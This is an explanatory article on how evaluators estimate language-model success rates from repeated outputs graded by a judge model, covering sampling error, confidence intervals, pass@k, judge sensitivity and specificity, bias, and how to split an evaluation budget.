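# Estimating success rates from repeated model outputs scored by a judge model, and how reliable the estimates are

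## How a judge's verdicts become a success rate

A language model's success rate on a task is the probability that a new answer from the model meets the task's criterion. Evaluators estimate it by sending the model the same prompt several times, having a second model, the judge, pass or fail each answer, and reporting the fraction that passes. Collecting more answers reduces the random variation in this fraction but doesn't correct for the judge's mistakes, which can also shift it.

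### The procedure

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model can adapt a cake recipe for someone who cannot eat gluten.

1. The evaluator fixes the *item*, the one prompt or task whose success rate is in question. Here it is a request to rewrite a given recipe without gluten and to state a quantity for every ingredient.
2. The evaluator sends the item to the model k times, each time in a new conversation. Each answer that comes back is a *generation*. Let k be 10.
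3. A *judge*, the model that does the grading, returns one *verdict* on each generation: pass if the recipe is free of gluten and complete in its quantities, fail otherwise.
4. The evaluator divides the passes by k. Seven passes in ten give an estimate of 0.7.

If each verdict v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimated success rate is the mean of the k verdicts, (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k) / k. Another ten recipes from the same model might well give six passes, or nine.

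Published evaluations repeat this for each item in a fixed set, called a benchmark, and average the results. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, asked 25 models 522 questions about images and video clips, with three attempts per question. They treated the share of correct attempts on each item as the probability that one sampled response solves it, and averaged those shares to get their headline score. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, did the same with 70 workplace requests about spreadsheets and five attempts per request. With three attempts, an item's estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the score's precision comes mostly from the number of items.

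Garre and colleagues exclude from the denominator any attempt that ends in an error or runs past 60 minutes, but they grade an attempt that uses up its 200 turns as an empty response. Their fraction therefore estimates the success rate among runs that end within 60 minutes without an error, which may differ from the rate among all runs.

### Why a single item has a success probability

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, and the answers mostly repeat. Above zero, each attempt at an item is like a toss of a weighted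 coin, with a fixed probability of success.

A model's probability of success can differ greatly between problems that look alike. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) estimated this probability for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on three short programming problems. Codex succeeded with probability 0.9 at adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 at summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 at reversing a simple letter-shuffling code. A single attempt at the last problem would almost always fail and suggest that Codex could not solve it, but 200 attempts would yield one success on average.

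A success rate depends on both the model and its settings. Chen and colleagues found that one small Codex model did best at a temperature of 0.2 when a single sample had to succeed, and at 0.8 when at least one of a hundred samples had to succeed. Guo and colleagues left temperature at each provider's default, so their rates describe the models as customers ordinarily use them.

Many current evaluations test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. One generation is then one complete run. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) counted attempts this way in *Large Language Monkeys* when they had a model fix real software bugs. Each attempt counted once, no matter how many exchanges between the model and its tools it took.

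A model can get an intermediate success rate by guessing, without being partly competent. As a control, Guo and colleagues re-ran their strongest model, GPT-6-astra, with the pictures removed. Of the 522 items, the model passed 67 at least once in three attempts and only 4 all three times. One question asked whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat. The model correctly answered "behind" on the first attempt, then changed its answer on the second and third. Its estimated success rate on that item is 1/3, even though it was guessing every time.

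### Why evaluators use judges, and where the method came from

Some of the early work with repeated sampling was in programming, where no judge is needed. In 2019 Kulal and others sampled several programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what a program does. In 2021 Chen and colleagues applied the same measure to Codex, drawing 200 programs for each of 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% when at least one of 100 samples had to pass. The second figure is an at-least-one rate, known in this setting as pass@k. The same measure works for formal proofs, since a proof checker accepts or rejects each one mechanically.

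Most requests have no such checker. A robot told to move all objects into a basket may take them in any order, so comparing its plan with one stored sequence of actions would mark correct plans as wrong. *ALRM* (2026) gives this as its reason for using a language model to grade robot plans. Garre and colleagues similarly argue that, for spreadsheets, no single reference text captures all the conditions an answer must meet for a professional to accept it, including what it must leave out.

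People can check such answers, but doing so is slow and expensive. Three attempts by each of 25 models at 522 items produce about 39,000 answers. LLM judges, which are general language models instructed to grade, were introduced to address this problem, and the early work on them dates from 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that rule-based programs and measures of word overlap both fail on open-ended questions. They reported that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Much of that work asked judges to choose the better of two answers. A success rate requires a verdict on each answer by itself, and agreement on preferences does not show how accurate those verdicts are.

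### Two kinds of judge

A reward model is trained to give an answer a numerical score. Developers build reward models mainly to steer the training of other models, and often train the reward models on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes using a reward model to choose between two answers by scoring each separately and picking the one with the higher score. A verdict on a single answer also requires a threshold score that the answer must reach to pass.

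Evaluators set the threshold in different ways.

- Some build it into the training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained a model to score harmfulness and added terms to the training objective that place an imaginary borderline response between the safe and unsafe ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) likewise trains a cost model and counts a response as harmful when its score exceeds zero.
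- Others fit it to data. The reward model in *GroundedDream* (2026) scores short windows of a predicted video of a robot at work, and the average of the two highest scores stands for the whole run. The threshold is the one that gave the best macro-F1, a measure that weights successes and failures equally, on 500 calibration runs. It then stays fixed for every robot policy under comparison.
- A round number is also common. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took scores from a commercial toxicity classifier and counted any text at 0.5 or above as toxic.

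An LLM judge usually works from a rubric, a written list of what a successful answer must contain. In the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, the judge (Claude Opus 5) receives the question, a reference answer written by a person, the rubric and the candidate answer, but not the picture. It marks each criterion met or unmet, and the candidate answer passes only if it meets them all. Garre and colleagues apply the same rule to longer rubrics, which average about 11 criteria and have up to 30. Their judge is itself an agent that can open the spreadsheet and run code to check a claim.

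Long rubrics make the combined verdict more sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of met criteria as unmet, and its errors are independent, it will fail about 20% of perfect answers to an 11-criterion item.

The two kinds of judge now overlap. Some LLM judges give a grade, which the evaluator converts to pass or fail using a threshold, as with a reward model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains that a generative reward model writes an assessment and a verdict, like an LLM judge, and that its score comes from the probability it assigned to the verdict word. To interpret a success rate, readers need the whole rule that turns an answer into pass or fail, including the prompt, the rubric and the threshold.

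### What the rates are for

The most common use of a success rate is to compare models. Garre and colleagues ranked 20 model configurations, as they stood in September 2026, by their average per-item rate. Gemini 4 Argon came first at 38.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 was second at 30.3%, and the median configuration scored 19.3%.

In safety research, "success" means that the harmful behaviour occurred, and a judge "passes" a generation when it detects that behaviour. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and measured how often at least one was toxic. GPT-2, a 2019 model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of prompts, even when the prompts themselves were not toxic. An at-least-one rate suits rare behaviour, because a model that gives a harmful answer once in a hundred times will give none in most small samples but will still give some every day if many people use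 it.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which describes an automated testing tool from Anthropic, instead measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs across different scenarios. The tool invents scenarios that might draw out the behaviour, runs them with the model under test, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. The reported rate is the share of transcripts scoring 7 or more. Most scenarios run only once within a suite of 100, so this rate is an average over many scenarios, and the rate on any one of them remains almost unknown.

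Trainers use per-item success rates to choose prompts. Several reinforcement-learning methods compare a model's answers to the same prompt and reinforce the better ones. If every answer passes or every answer fails, no answer is better than the others, so prompts of medium difficulty are the most useful. Other methods look for hard prompts. *P^2O* (2026) samples six answers to each training problem and treats a problem as hard if at most one is correct. With six answers, one more or one fewer correct by chance can change whether a problem counts as hard.

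### Two ways to repeat

"We ran it five times" can mean that the evaluator sampled five outputs and had the model judge each once, or sampled one output and had the model judge it five times.

Sampling new generations shows *generation noise*, the variation in the evaluated model's answers from one attempt to the next. Judging one generation repeatedly shows *judge noise*, the variation in the judge's verdicts on the same text. An LLM judge samples its output too, so it can pass a borderline recipe on one run and fail it on the next.

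Gupta and colleagues measured both generation noise and judge noise. To measure generation noise, they ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores varied most for scenarios with middling average scores, and little for those that nearly always or almost never drew out the behaviour. To measure judge noise, they had each judge score 50 fixed transcripts five times. The amount of variation depended heavily on the judge. The scores in the first experiment also include a little variation from the tool, which improvises the user's side of the conversation, as well as the tested model's own variation.

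Judging the same output repeatedly and generating more outputs are poor substitutes for each other. Judging three recipes five times each gives 15 verdicts, but rejudging them doesn't show what a fourth recipe would have looked like. Judging 15 recipes once each requires generating 12 more, but it averages out both the variation between recipes and the judge's inconsistency, though it doesn't show how much of the scatter came from the judge.

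Neither kind of repetition can reveal that a judge makes the same error every time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings agree perfectly with one another but are all wrong.

### The true rate and the judged rate

The *true success rate* of an item is the probability that a fresh generation actually meets the criterion. The *judged success rate* is the probability that the judge passes a fresh generation. The fraction of k generations that the judge passes estimates the judged rate. As k grows, this fraction converges to the judged rate, but any gap between the judged and true rates, called the *judge bias*, remains.

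Measuring a judge's errors requires a standard for which generations truly succeeded. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use human judgement as that standard and describe a judge by two probabilities. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly successful generations that the judge passes. *Specificity* is the share of truly failed generations that the judge fails. Estimating them requires a *calibration set*, a collection of generations that each have both a judge's verdict and a trusted label.

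A small real case comes from robotics. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, trained a robot arm on tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard, and used a model that takes in video to decide whether each run had succeeded. They labelled 40 runs by hand and compared the labels with the model's plain yes-or-no answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: success | 15 | 7 | 22 |
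| Human label: failure | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 40 |

The first row gives a sensitivity of 15 out of 22, or 68%, and the second gives a specificity of 10 out of 18, or 56%. Youden's J is their sum minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. This judge's J is 0.24.

The judge's overall success rate is much closer to the human one than its individual verdicts are to the human labels. By the human labels, 22 of the 40 runs succeeded (55%), and by the judge's verdicts, 23 did (57.5%). The judge was wrong about 15 runs, but its seven wrongful fails and eight wrongful passes happened to nearly cancel in this mix of successes and failures. For a robot that seldom succeeded, the wrongful passes would outnumber the wrongful fails, and the judged rate would be too high. Agreement between the overall rates is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable,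 and the four counts in the table are much more informative. With only 22 successes and 18 failures, even those counts give only rough estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

The robotics team considered the plain yes-or-no answer too optimistic, so they passed a run only if the judge model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. Wrongful passes fell substantially. Raising the threshold on a given score can only turn passes into fails, so specificity rises or stays the same, while sensitivity falls or stays the same. The judged success rate also drops, even though the robot's behavior hasn't changed.

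## What probability theory says about few samples

Suppose for now that the judge never makes a mistake, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 1. The judged success rate then equals the true one, and the only remaining error is generation noise. Probability theory gives the size of this error if every generation on an item succeeds with the same probability p and the outcome of one generation has no effect on another. Sampling each answer in a new conversation with the same settings meets both conditions. Letting the model read the error message from its last attempt does not, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes such retries from its analysis.

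### The standard error of one item's rate

Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. A single verdict then has mean p. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the mean of the squared verdict is also p, and the variance (the mean of the square minus the square of the mean) is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of k verdicts has variance kp(1 − p). The estimated rate is this sum divided by k, and dividing a quantity by k divides its variance by k². That leaves p(1 − p)/k. Its square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and p:

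standard error = √(p(1 − p) / k)

| Generations (k) | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Halving the error takes four times as many generations. If a model adapts the cake recipe correctly half the time, ten attempts will give three or fewer passes, or seven or more, about a third of the time. The error is smaller for rates near 0 or 1, but it can still be large compared with the rate. At p = 0.1, an estimate from ten generations has a standard error of 0.09.

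### What five answers can rule out

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to infer from the number of passes which values of p could plausibly have produced it. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.

Clopper and Pearson published the standard exact method for computing a confidence interval in 1934. The interval contains every value of p that is reasonably consistent with the observed count. Suppose 3 of 5 recipes pass. If p were 0.147, three or more would pass only 2.5% of the time, and if p were 0.947, three or fewer would pass only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.15 to 0.95, so the five answers rule out little more than a model that almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

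When all k generations fail, the useful figure is an upper limit on p. The chance of this happening is (1 − p)^k, and the one-sided 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/k). The limit is about 0.45 for zero passes in 5 generations, 0.26 for zero in 10, and 0.03 for zero in 100. For large k, it is close to 3/k. A safety tester needs 299 answers without a harmful behaviour to show with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than one in a hundred answers.

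Many evaluators use a simpler interval, the estimated rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and calculate the standard error by substituting the estimate for the unknown p. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution. With only five draws, the approximation can be poor, because the estimate can take only six values and its distribution is lopsided unless p is 0.5. Substituting the estimate for p causes another problem. When all five answers fail, the calculated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. An item with p = 0.1 fails all five times in 59% of experiments, so the supposed 95% interval excludes the true rate at least that often.

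Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulation to measure how often normal 95% intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 outcomes. Even with 100 outcomes, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed outcomes, also contained it too rarely. The extreme case shows why, since resampling five fails can only yield five fails. In the simulation each outcome stands for a different benchmark question, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated answers to one item.

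Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The first, the Wilson interval, keeps the normal approximation but leaves the unknown p in the standard error and solves for it, which prevents the interval from shrinking to zero width or extending past 0 or 1. The second, a Bayesian method, starts from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test, and updates it with the results to get a *posterior*. If all values from 0 to 1 were equally plausible beforehand, the posterior after c passes in k generations is a Beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and k − c + 1, and its mean is (c + 1)/(k + 2). For 3 passes in 5, the posterior is Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 4/7, or 0.57.

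| Method | 95% interval, 3 passes in 5 | 95% interval, 0 passes in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.17 to 1.03 | 0 to 0 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Wilson | 0.23 to 0.88 | 0 to 0.43 |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.22 to 0.88 | 0.004 to 0.46 |

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for zero passes is 0.52 here, rather than 0.45 as above, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error on each side. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

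The posterior also gives the probability that p lies in any given range. After 3 passes in 5, the probability that p is above 50% is 66%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate posterior for every prompt in a benchmark and combines them to answer questions that an average can't, such as how many prompts have a success rate above 95%.

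The main weakness of a Bayesian estimate from few samples is its dependence on the prior. With a uniform prior, zero passes in 5 trials gives a posterior mean of 1/7, or 14%, which is a poor guess for a harmful behaviour that probably occurs once in ten thousand answers. The choice of prior matters less for ranking models. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proves that posterior means under a uniform prior rank models in the same order as their average scores, provided each model has the same number of trials.

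### Unlucky items and selected items

A model with a success rate of p = 0.1 on an item will fail all of 8 attempts 43% of the time, since 0.9⁸ = 0.43. Discarding items with no successes therefore removes many that the model can solve. The training method *P^2O* classifies a problem as hard when at most one of six answers is correct. A problem with a true success rate of 0.3 would meet that criterion about 42% of the time.

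Picking out the items with extreme observed rates adds a second error, because of regression to the mean. The items with the lowest observed rates include some that are truly hard and some that had bad luck, and the bad luck does not carry over to the next test. If a benchmark's true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Beta formula gives an average true rate of 1/10 for the items that failed all 8 attempts. When the same model answers those items again, their score will rise from 0 to about 10%. A developer who had changed the prompt between the two tests might well credit the new prompt for the increase.

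The remedy is to select items with one set of generations and measure them with another. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement in language models, used 8 answers per problem to select problems of medium difficulty. It then measured each selected problem again with 128 new answers before comparing any later version of the model. The average solve rate was 0.522 in the first measurement and 0.552 in the second, and fewer problems had solve rates near the middle than the selection had aimed for. The second measurement served as the baseline, so that luck in the selection would not be mistaken for a gain or a loss.

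Without a fresh baseline, it is hard to tell regression to the mean from real change. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive versions of Llama and Qwen item by item. Items with low accuracy under the old version mostly improved, and items with high accuracy mostly got worse, as expected from regression. However, Llama got worse at physics and Qwen got worse at law. Regression does not depend on subject, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

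### Estimating the at-least-one rate

If a generation succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k generations succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Replacing p with the observed success rate gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the formula is curved and underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it. Suppose p is 0.1 and the evaluator draws 10 generations to estimate the chance of at least one success in 5. The true value is 0.41, but the estimate averages 0.35. Drawing more generations brings the average closer to the true value, which unfairly favours whichever model the evaluator sampled more. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remained even when the number of generations was more than 5 times k.

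They use a different estimate. With n generations, of which c succeed,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k generations that contain no success. If one generation in ten succeeds, exactly half of the groups of five include it, so the estimate is 0.5, against 0.41 from the obvious formula. The estimate is unbiased because any group of k different generations is itself a fair trial of k attempts. The obvious formula is equivalent to drawing k answers from the ten and putting each one back, so it can count the same failed answer several times.

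An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. When n equals k, there is only one group, so the estimate for an item is either 0 or 1. Hariri and colleagues argue against using pass@k to rank models. They simulated 11 models as sets of weighted coins, one coin for each of 30 questions, and found that rankings by average success rate converged to the true order after fewer trials than rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8.

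But the two measures can disagree even with unlimited samples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves every problem with probability 0.1 and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the better average, 0.5 against 0.1. But if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, the first will eventually solve every problem, while the second will still solve only half. An evaluator who wants to know what many attempts can achieve still needs the at-least-one rate, and should draw many more than k generations to estimate it.

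The pass@k formula needs at least k answers per item, which may be impractical when k is in the thousands. The usual way to extrapolate to larger k is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points used for this fit differ in precision and are not independent, because they all come from the same answers. They instead assume that the items' true success rates follow a Beta distribution, and choose the one that best fits the counts of successes. An item with 0 successes in 10 is then evidence of a low rate, but not necessarily a rate of zero. The prediction depends almost entirely on how many items have rates close to zero, and small samples are least informative about those items, so Kazdan and colleagues give most of their samples to the items that look hardest.

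### Averaging over many items

Most published scores are averages over N items, and the average is far more precise than the rate on any one of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a larger population of similar items. The average then varies for two reasons: another draw would have contained easier or harder items, and another run would have produced different answers. With k generations per item,

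variance of the average = (between-item variance + mean of p(1 − p) / k) / N

The between-item variance measures how much the true rates differ across items. The within-item variance is the mean of p(1 − p), which is the generation noise of a typical item.

Suppose 100 items have a between-item variance of 0.08 and a within-item variance of 0.17. These are close to the 1/12 and 1/6 that Miller derives for items whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

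| Generations per item | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.031 |
| No limit | 0.028 |

Extra generations per item reduce only the within-item part of the variance, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Adding new items reduces both the within-item and between-item parts. Five hundred generations give a standard error of 0.034 with 100 items and five generations each, and 0.022 with 500 items and one generation each. Many specialised fields don't have 500 items, because experts have to write each one by hand.

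Answers to the same item tend to succeed or fail together, so treating the 500 answers to 100 items as 500 independent results is a mistake. It would give a standard error of 0.022 here too, when the correct figure is 0.034. Miller advises averaging the answers to each item first, then computing the standard error from the N averages.

The larger population matters only if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about it. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where only the score on those questions matters. For a fixed list, between-item variance no longer contributes to the standard error, which falls from 0.034 to 0.018 with five generations per item. Readers can't interpret an error bar unless the report says whether it applies to the fixed list or the larger population.

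Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce generation noise and gives a worked example. On a true-or-false test whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature zero turns every rate above 0.5 into 1 and every rate below it into 0. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it. If the rates are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average also changes, from 2/3 to 3/4.

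Miller multiplies the standard error by 1.96 to get an interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider unsafe with fewer than a few hundred items. They disagree only about the interval, since the variance formula holds for any number of items. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in related groups, much like repeated answers to one item. Intervals based on the normal distribution were too narrow in small datasets, even after a correction for the grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every dataset size. For a benchmark of 30 items, the simulations support Bowyer and colleagues' view.

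### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same items, hard items lower both scores, so much of the between-item variance cancels out of the difference. Suppose both models have the variances used above and their true rates have a correlation of 0.8 across items. The between-item variance of the difference is then 2 × 0.08 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.032. The within-item variance doubles to 0.34 because each model's answers vary independently. With 100 items, the standard error of the difference is 0.061 with one generation per item and 0.032 with five, and it approaches 0.018 as the number of generations per item grows.

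Repeated sampling therefore helps much more when comparing two models than when scoring one. It can cut the error by about 70% here, compared with 43% for one model's average. This requires taking the difference between the models' scores on each item before averaging. Combining their separate standard errors ignores the correlation between the scores and gives a standard error of 0.048 at five generations, which is 50% too large.

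### Why items look more different than they are

If 100 items all have a true success rate of 0.5 and each gets five generations, about three items will have no passes and about three will have five. On a chart, the items would appear to range from easy to impossible, even though they are all equally difficult.

The variance of the observed rates is the between-item variance plus the within-item variance divided by k. In the running example with five generations, that is 0.08 + 0.17/5, or 0.114, which overstates the true between-item variance by more than 40%. Adding items doesn't reduce this excess, because each new item's observed rate has the same sampling variance on average.

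The correction is to subtract the excess. If p̂ is an item's observed rate, then p̂(1 − p̂) underestimates p(1 − p) on average by a factor of (k − 1)/k, because a small sample varies less around its own mean than around the true one. Allowing for this, the estimate is

between-item variance ≈ variance of the p̂ values − mean of p̂(1 − p̂) / (k − 1)

In the example, the mean of p̂(1 − p̂) is about 0.136. Dividing by 4 gives 0.034, and subtracting that from 0.114 recovers 0.08. The correction needs at least two generations per item, because one verdict is not enough to tell whether an item is hard or failed by chance.

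Wang tested it on a mathematics benchmark that had 1,000 answers per question from each model. With only 5 of those answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of the between-item variance in the difference between two models had a typical error of 70%, even after resampling had expanded the set to 2,000 questions. The excess caused such a large relative error because similar models differ little on individual questions, which makes the true variance small.

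The correction is for describing how difficulty varies. The analyst should compute the standard error of the average from the uncorrected variance of the observed rates, because that variance includes generation noise, which also affects the average.

### New answers or repeated verdicts

So far the judge has been perfect. Now let it be inconsistent, so that it passes a given generation with some probability q, which is high for good answers and low for bad ones. The evaluator draws m generations on one item and collects r verdicts on each. The variance of the judged success rate is then

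G / m + J / (m × r)

where G is the variance of q from one generation to the next, and J is the mean of q(1 − q), the judge's inconsistency on a typical generation. More generations shrink both terms. More verdicts per generation shrink only the second. With one verdict each, the two terms add up to P(1 − P)/m, where P is the judged success rate, so all the earlier formulas still hold for P. Kher and colleagues point out that the rate then describes the whole pipeline, judge included, and no longer the evaluated model alone.

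For example, suppose half of a model's answers are good, and the judge has a 90% chance of giving the right verdict each time it reads an answer, with independent errors across readings. Then G is 0.16 and J is 0.09.

| Generations | Verdicts on each | Total verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.10 |

Judging the same five answers more times could not bring the error below 0.18. The judge's mistakes balance out here only because the true rate is 0.5; at any other rate, they would also bias the estimate.

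Some methods divide a budget of repeated verdicts unevenly, building on Neyman's 1934 rule of sampling most where the outcomes vary most. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) applies this rule to a single judge, giving more queries to the answers on which its scores vary more. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends it to several judges with different prices, and estimates their unknown variances as the verdicts come in. Both aim for precise scores on a fixed set of answers, so they reduce J/(m × r) efficiently but do not change G/m.

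The same rule can guide which items get more generations. To estimate the average over a fixed set, the best allocation is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which gives an item with p = 0.5 about 3.6 times as many generations as one with p = 0.02. Kher and colleagues choose each next prompt by how much they expect its answer to reduce their uncertainty about the number of prompts above a threshold. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43 to 44% fewer generations than an equal split. The method gained little on a set of harmful requests where the model's refusals hardly varied. They note that Bayesian posteriors remain valid when the next sample is chosen based on earlier results, whereas the usual confidence intervals are derived for sample sizes fixed in advance.

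Every judge on a panel can score every generation, which cancels the differences between lenient and strict judges but uses up the budget on few generations. Sending each generation to one randomly chosen judge allows more generations but adds noise that depends on which judges are drawn. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows that the full panel is better than random assignment only when the differences between judges are large compared with the variation between generations. It proposes assigning judges in rotation, so that each generation gets one verdict and every judge scores an equal share. Rotation does not remove any leniency that the whole panel shares.

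Cost can change the choice between new generations and repeated verdicts. If a generation costs a and a verdict costs b, m generations with r verdicts each cost m(a + r × b). For a given budget, the variance is lowest when r is close to √((J × a) / (G × b)), and a second verdict on each generation is worthwhile only if J × a is more than twice G × b. When generations and verdicts cost the same, the judge's inconsistency (J) would have to be more than twice the variation between generations (G). In the example above it is about half as large, so any extra money should go to new generations.

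Repeating the verdict can save money when the outputs come from long agent runs. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* puts the price of a verdict at a cent or less, while a long agent run can easily cost a dollar. When a run costs 100 times as much as a verdict, the best r in the example is 7 or 8 verdicts per run, which reaches the same precision as single verdicts for about 27% less money. Three verdicts per run already save 22%. A judge that is itself an agent costs much more per verdict, so repeating its verdicts saves less.

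## What probability theory says about judge errors

More generations do not reduce the judge bias. Its size depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and on the true rate itself.

### The judged-rate equation

A fresh generation can earn a pass in two ways. It can succeed, with probability p, and then pass with probability equal to the judge's sensitivity. Or it can fail, with probability 1 − p, and pass anyway, with probability 1 − specificity, which is the judge's *false-pass rate*. No generation does both, so the probabilities add. Writing P for the judged success rate,

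P = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model adapts the cake recipe correctly 30% of the time, and two judges grade its answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Passes from true successes | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Passes from failures | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| Judged success rate | 0.41 | 0.245 |
| Judge bias | +0.11 | −0.055 |

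One judge's verdicts give a success rate two-thirds higher than the other's for the same model, even though judge A is right on 83% of these recipes and judge B on 87.5%.

Collecting the terms in p gives a straight line, P = (1 − specificity) + p × Youden's J. For judge A, P is 0.20 for a model that never succeeds and 0.90 for one that always does. The slope, Youden's J, is 0.70, so a true difference of 0.10 between two models becomes a difference of 0.07 in P, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on both.

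Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this equation to argue that the raw fraction of passes is unbiased only when the judge is perfect. However, an imperfect judge's wrongful passes and wrongful fails cancel exactly at one true rate, which is 0.67 for judge A and 0.14 for judge B. Each judge overstates rates below that value and understates rates above it.

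Relative to the true rate, the bias is largest for rare behaviours. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the judged rate is about 2.1%. That is 21 times the true rate, and 96% of the flagged answers are harmless.

The equation holds for any collection of generations, provided it uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that collection. These rates can change with the items. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied eight LLM judges on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The judges' pass rates for correct and wrong answers both varied with question difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65, respectively. Error rates measured on easy items may therefore be wrong for hard ones, which matters for the Rogan–Gladen correction because it solves the equation for p using error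 rates from a calibration set.

### When more generations stop helping

The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. With one verdict on each of k generations, this is P(1 − P)/k + bias². The variance shrinks as k grows and the bias stays put, so the two are equal when

k = P(1 − P) / bias²

For judge A this is 0.242/0.0121, or about 20 generations. For judge B it is about 61. Beyond that point most of the squared error comes from bias, and further generations make the estimate more precise without reducing its bias. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) at a true rate of 0.30.

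| Generations | Perfect judge | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Replacing judge A with a perfect judge would reduce the estimate's error only slightly with five generations, but by more than half with 100. An evaluator with only a handful of generations should therefore collect more, and one with a hundred should spend money on a better judge or on human labels instead.

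Confidence intervals don't reflect the bias, because they describe only the uncertainty about P. With judge A, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate of 0.30 only about 38% of the time with 100 generations, and almost never with 1,000.

In a benchmark average, bias exceeds sampling error with far fewer generations per item, because sampling errors also average out across items. In the earlier example of 100 items with five generations each, the standard error was 0.034, and a bias of 0.11 is about three times that.

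### Equal accuracy, unfair comparison

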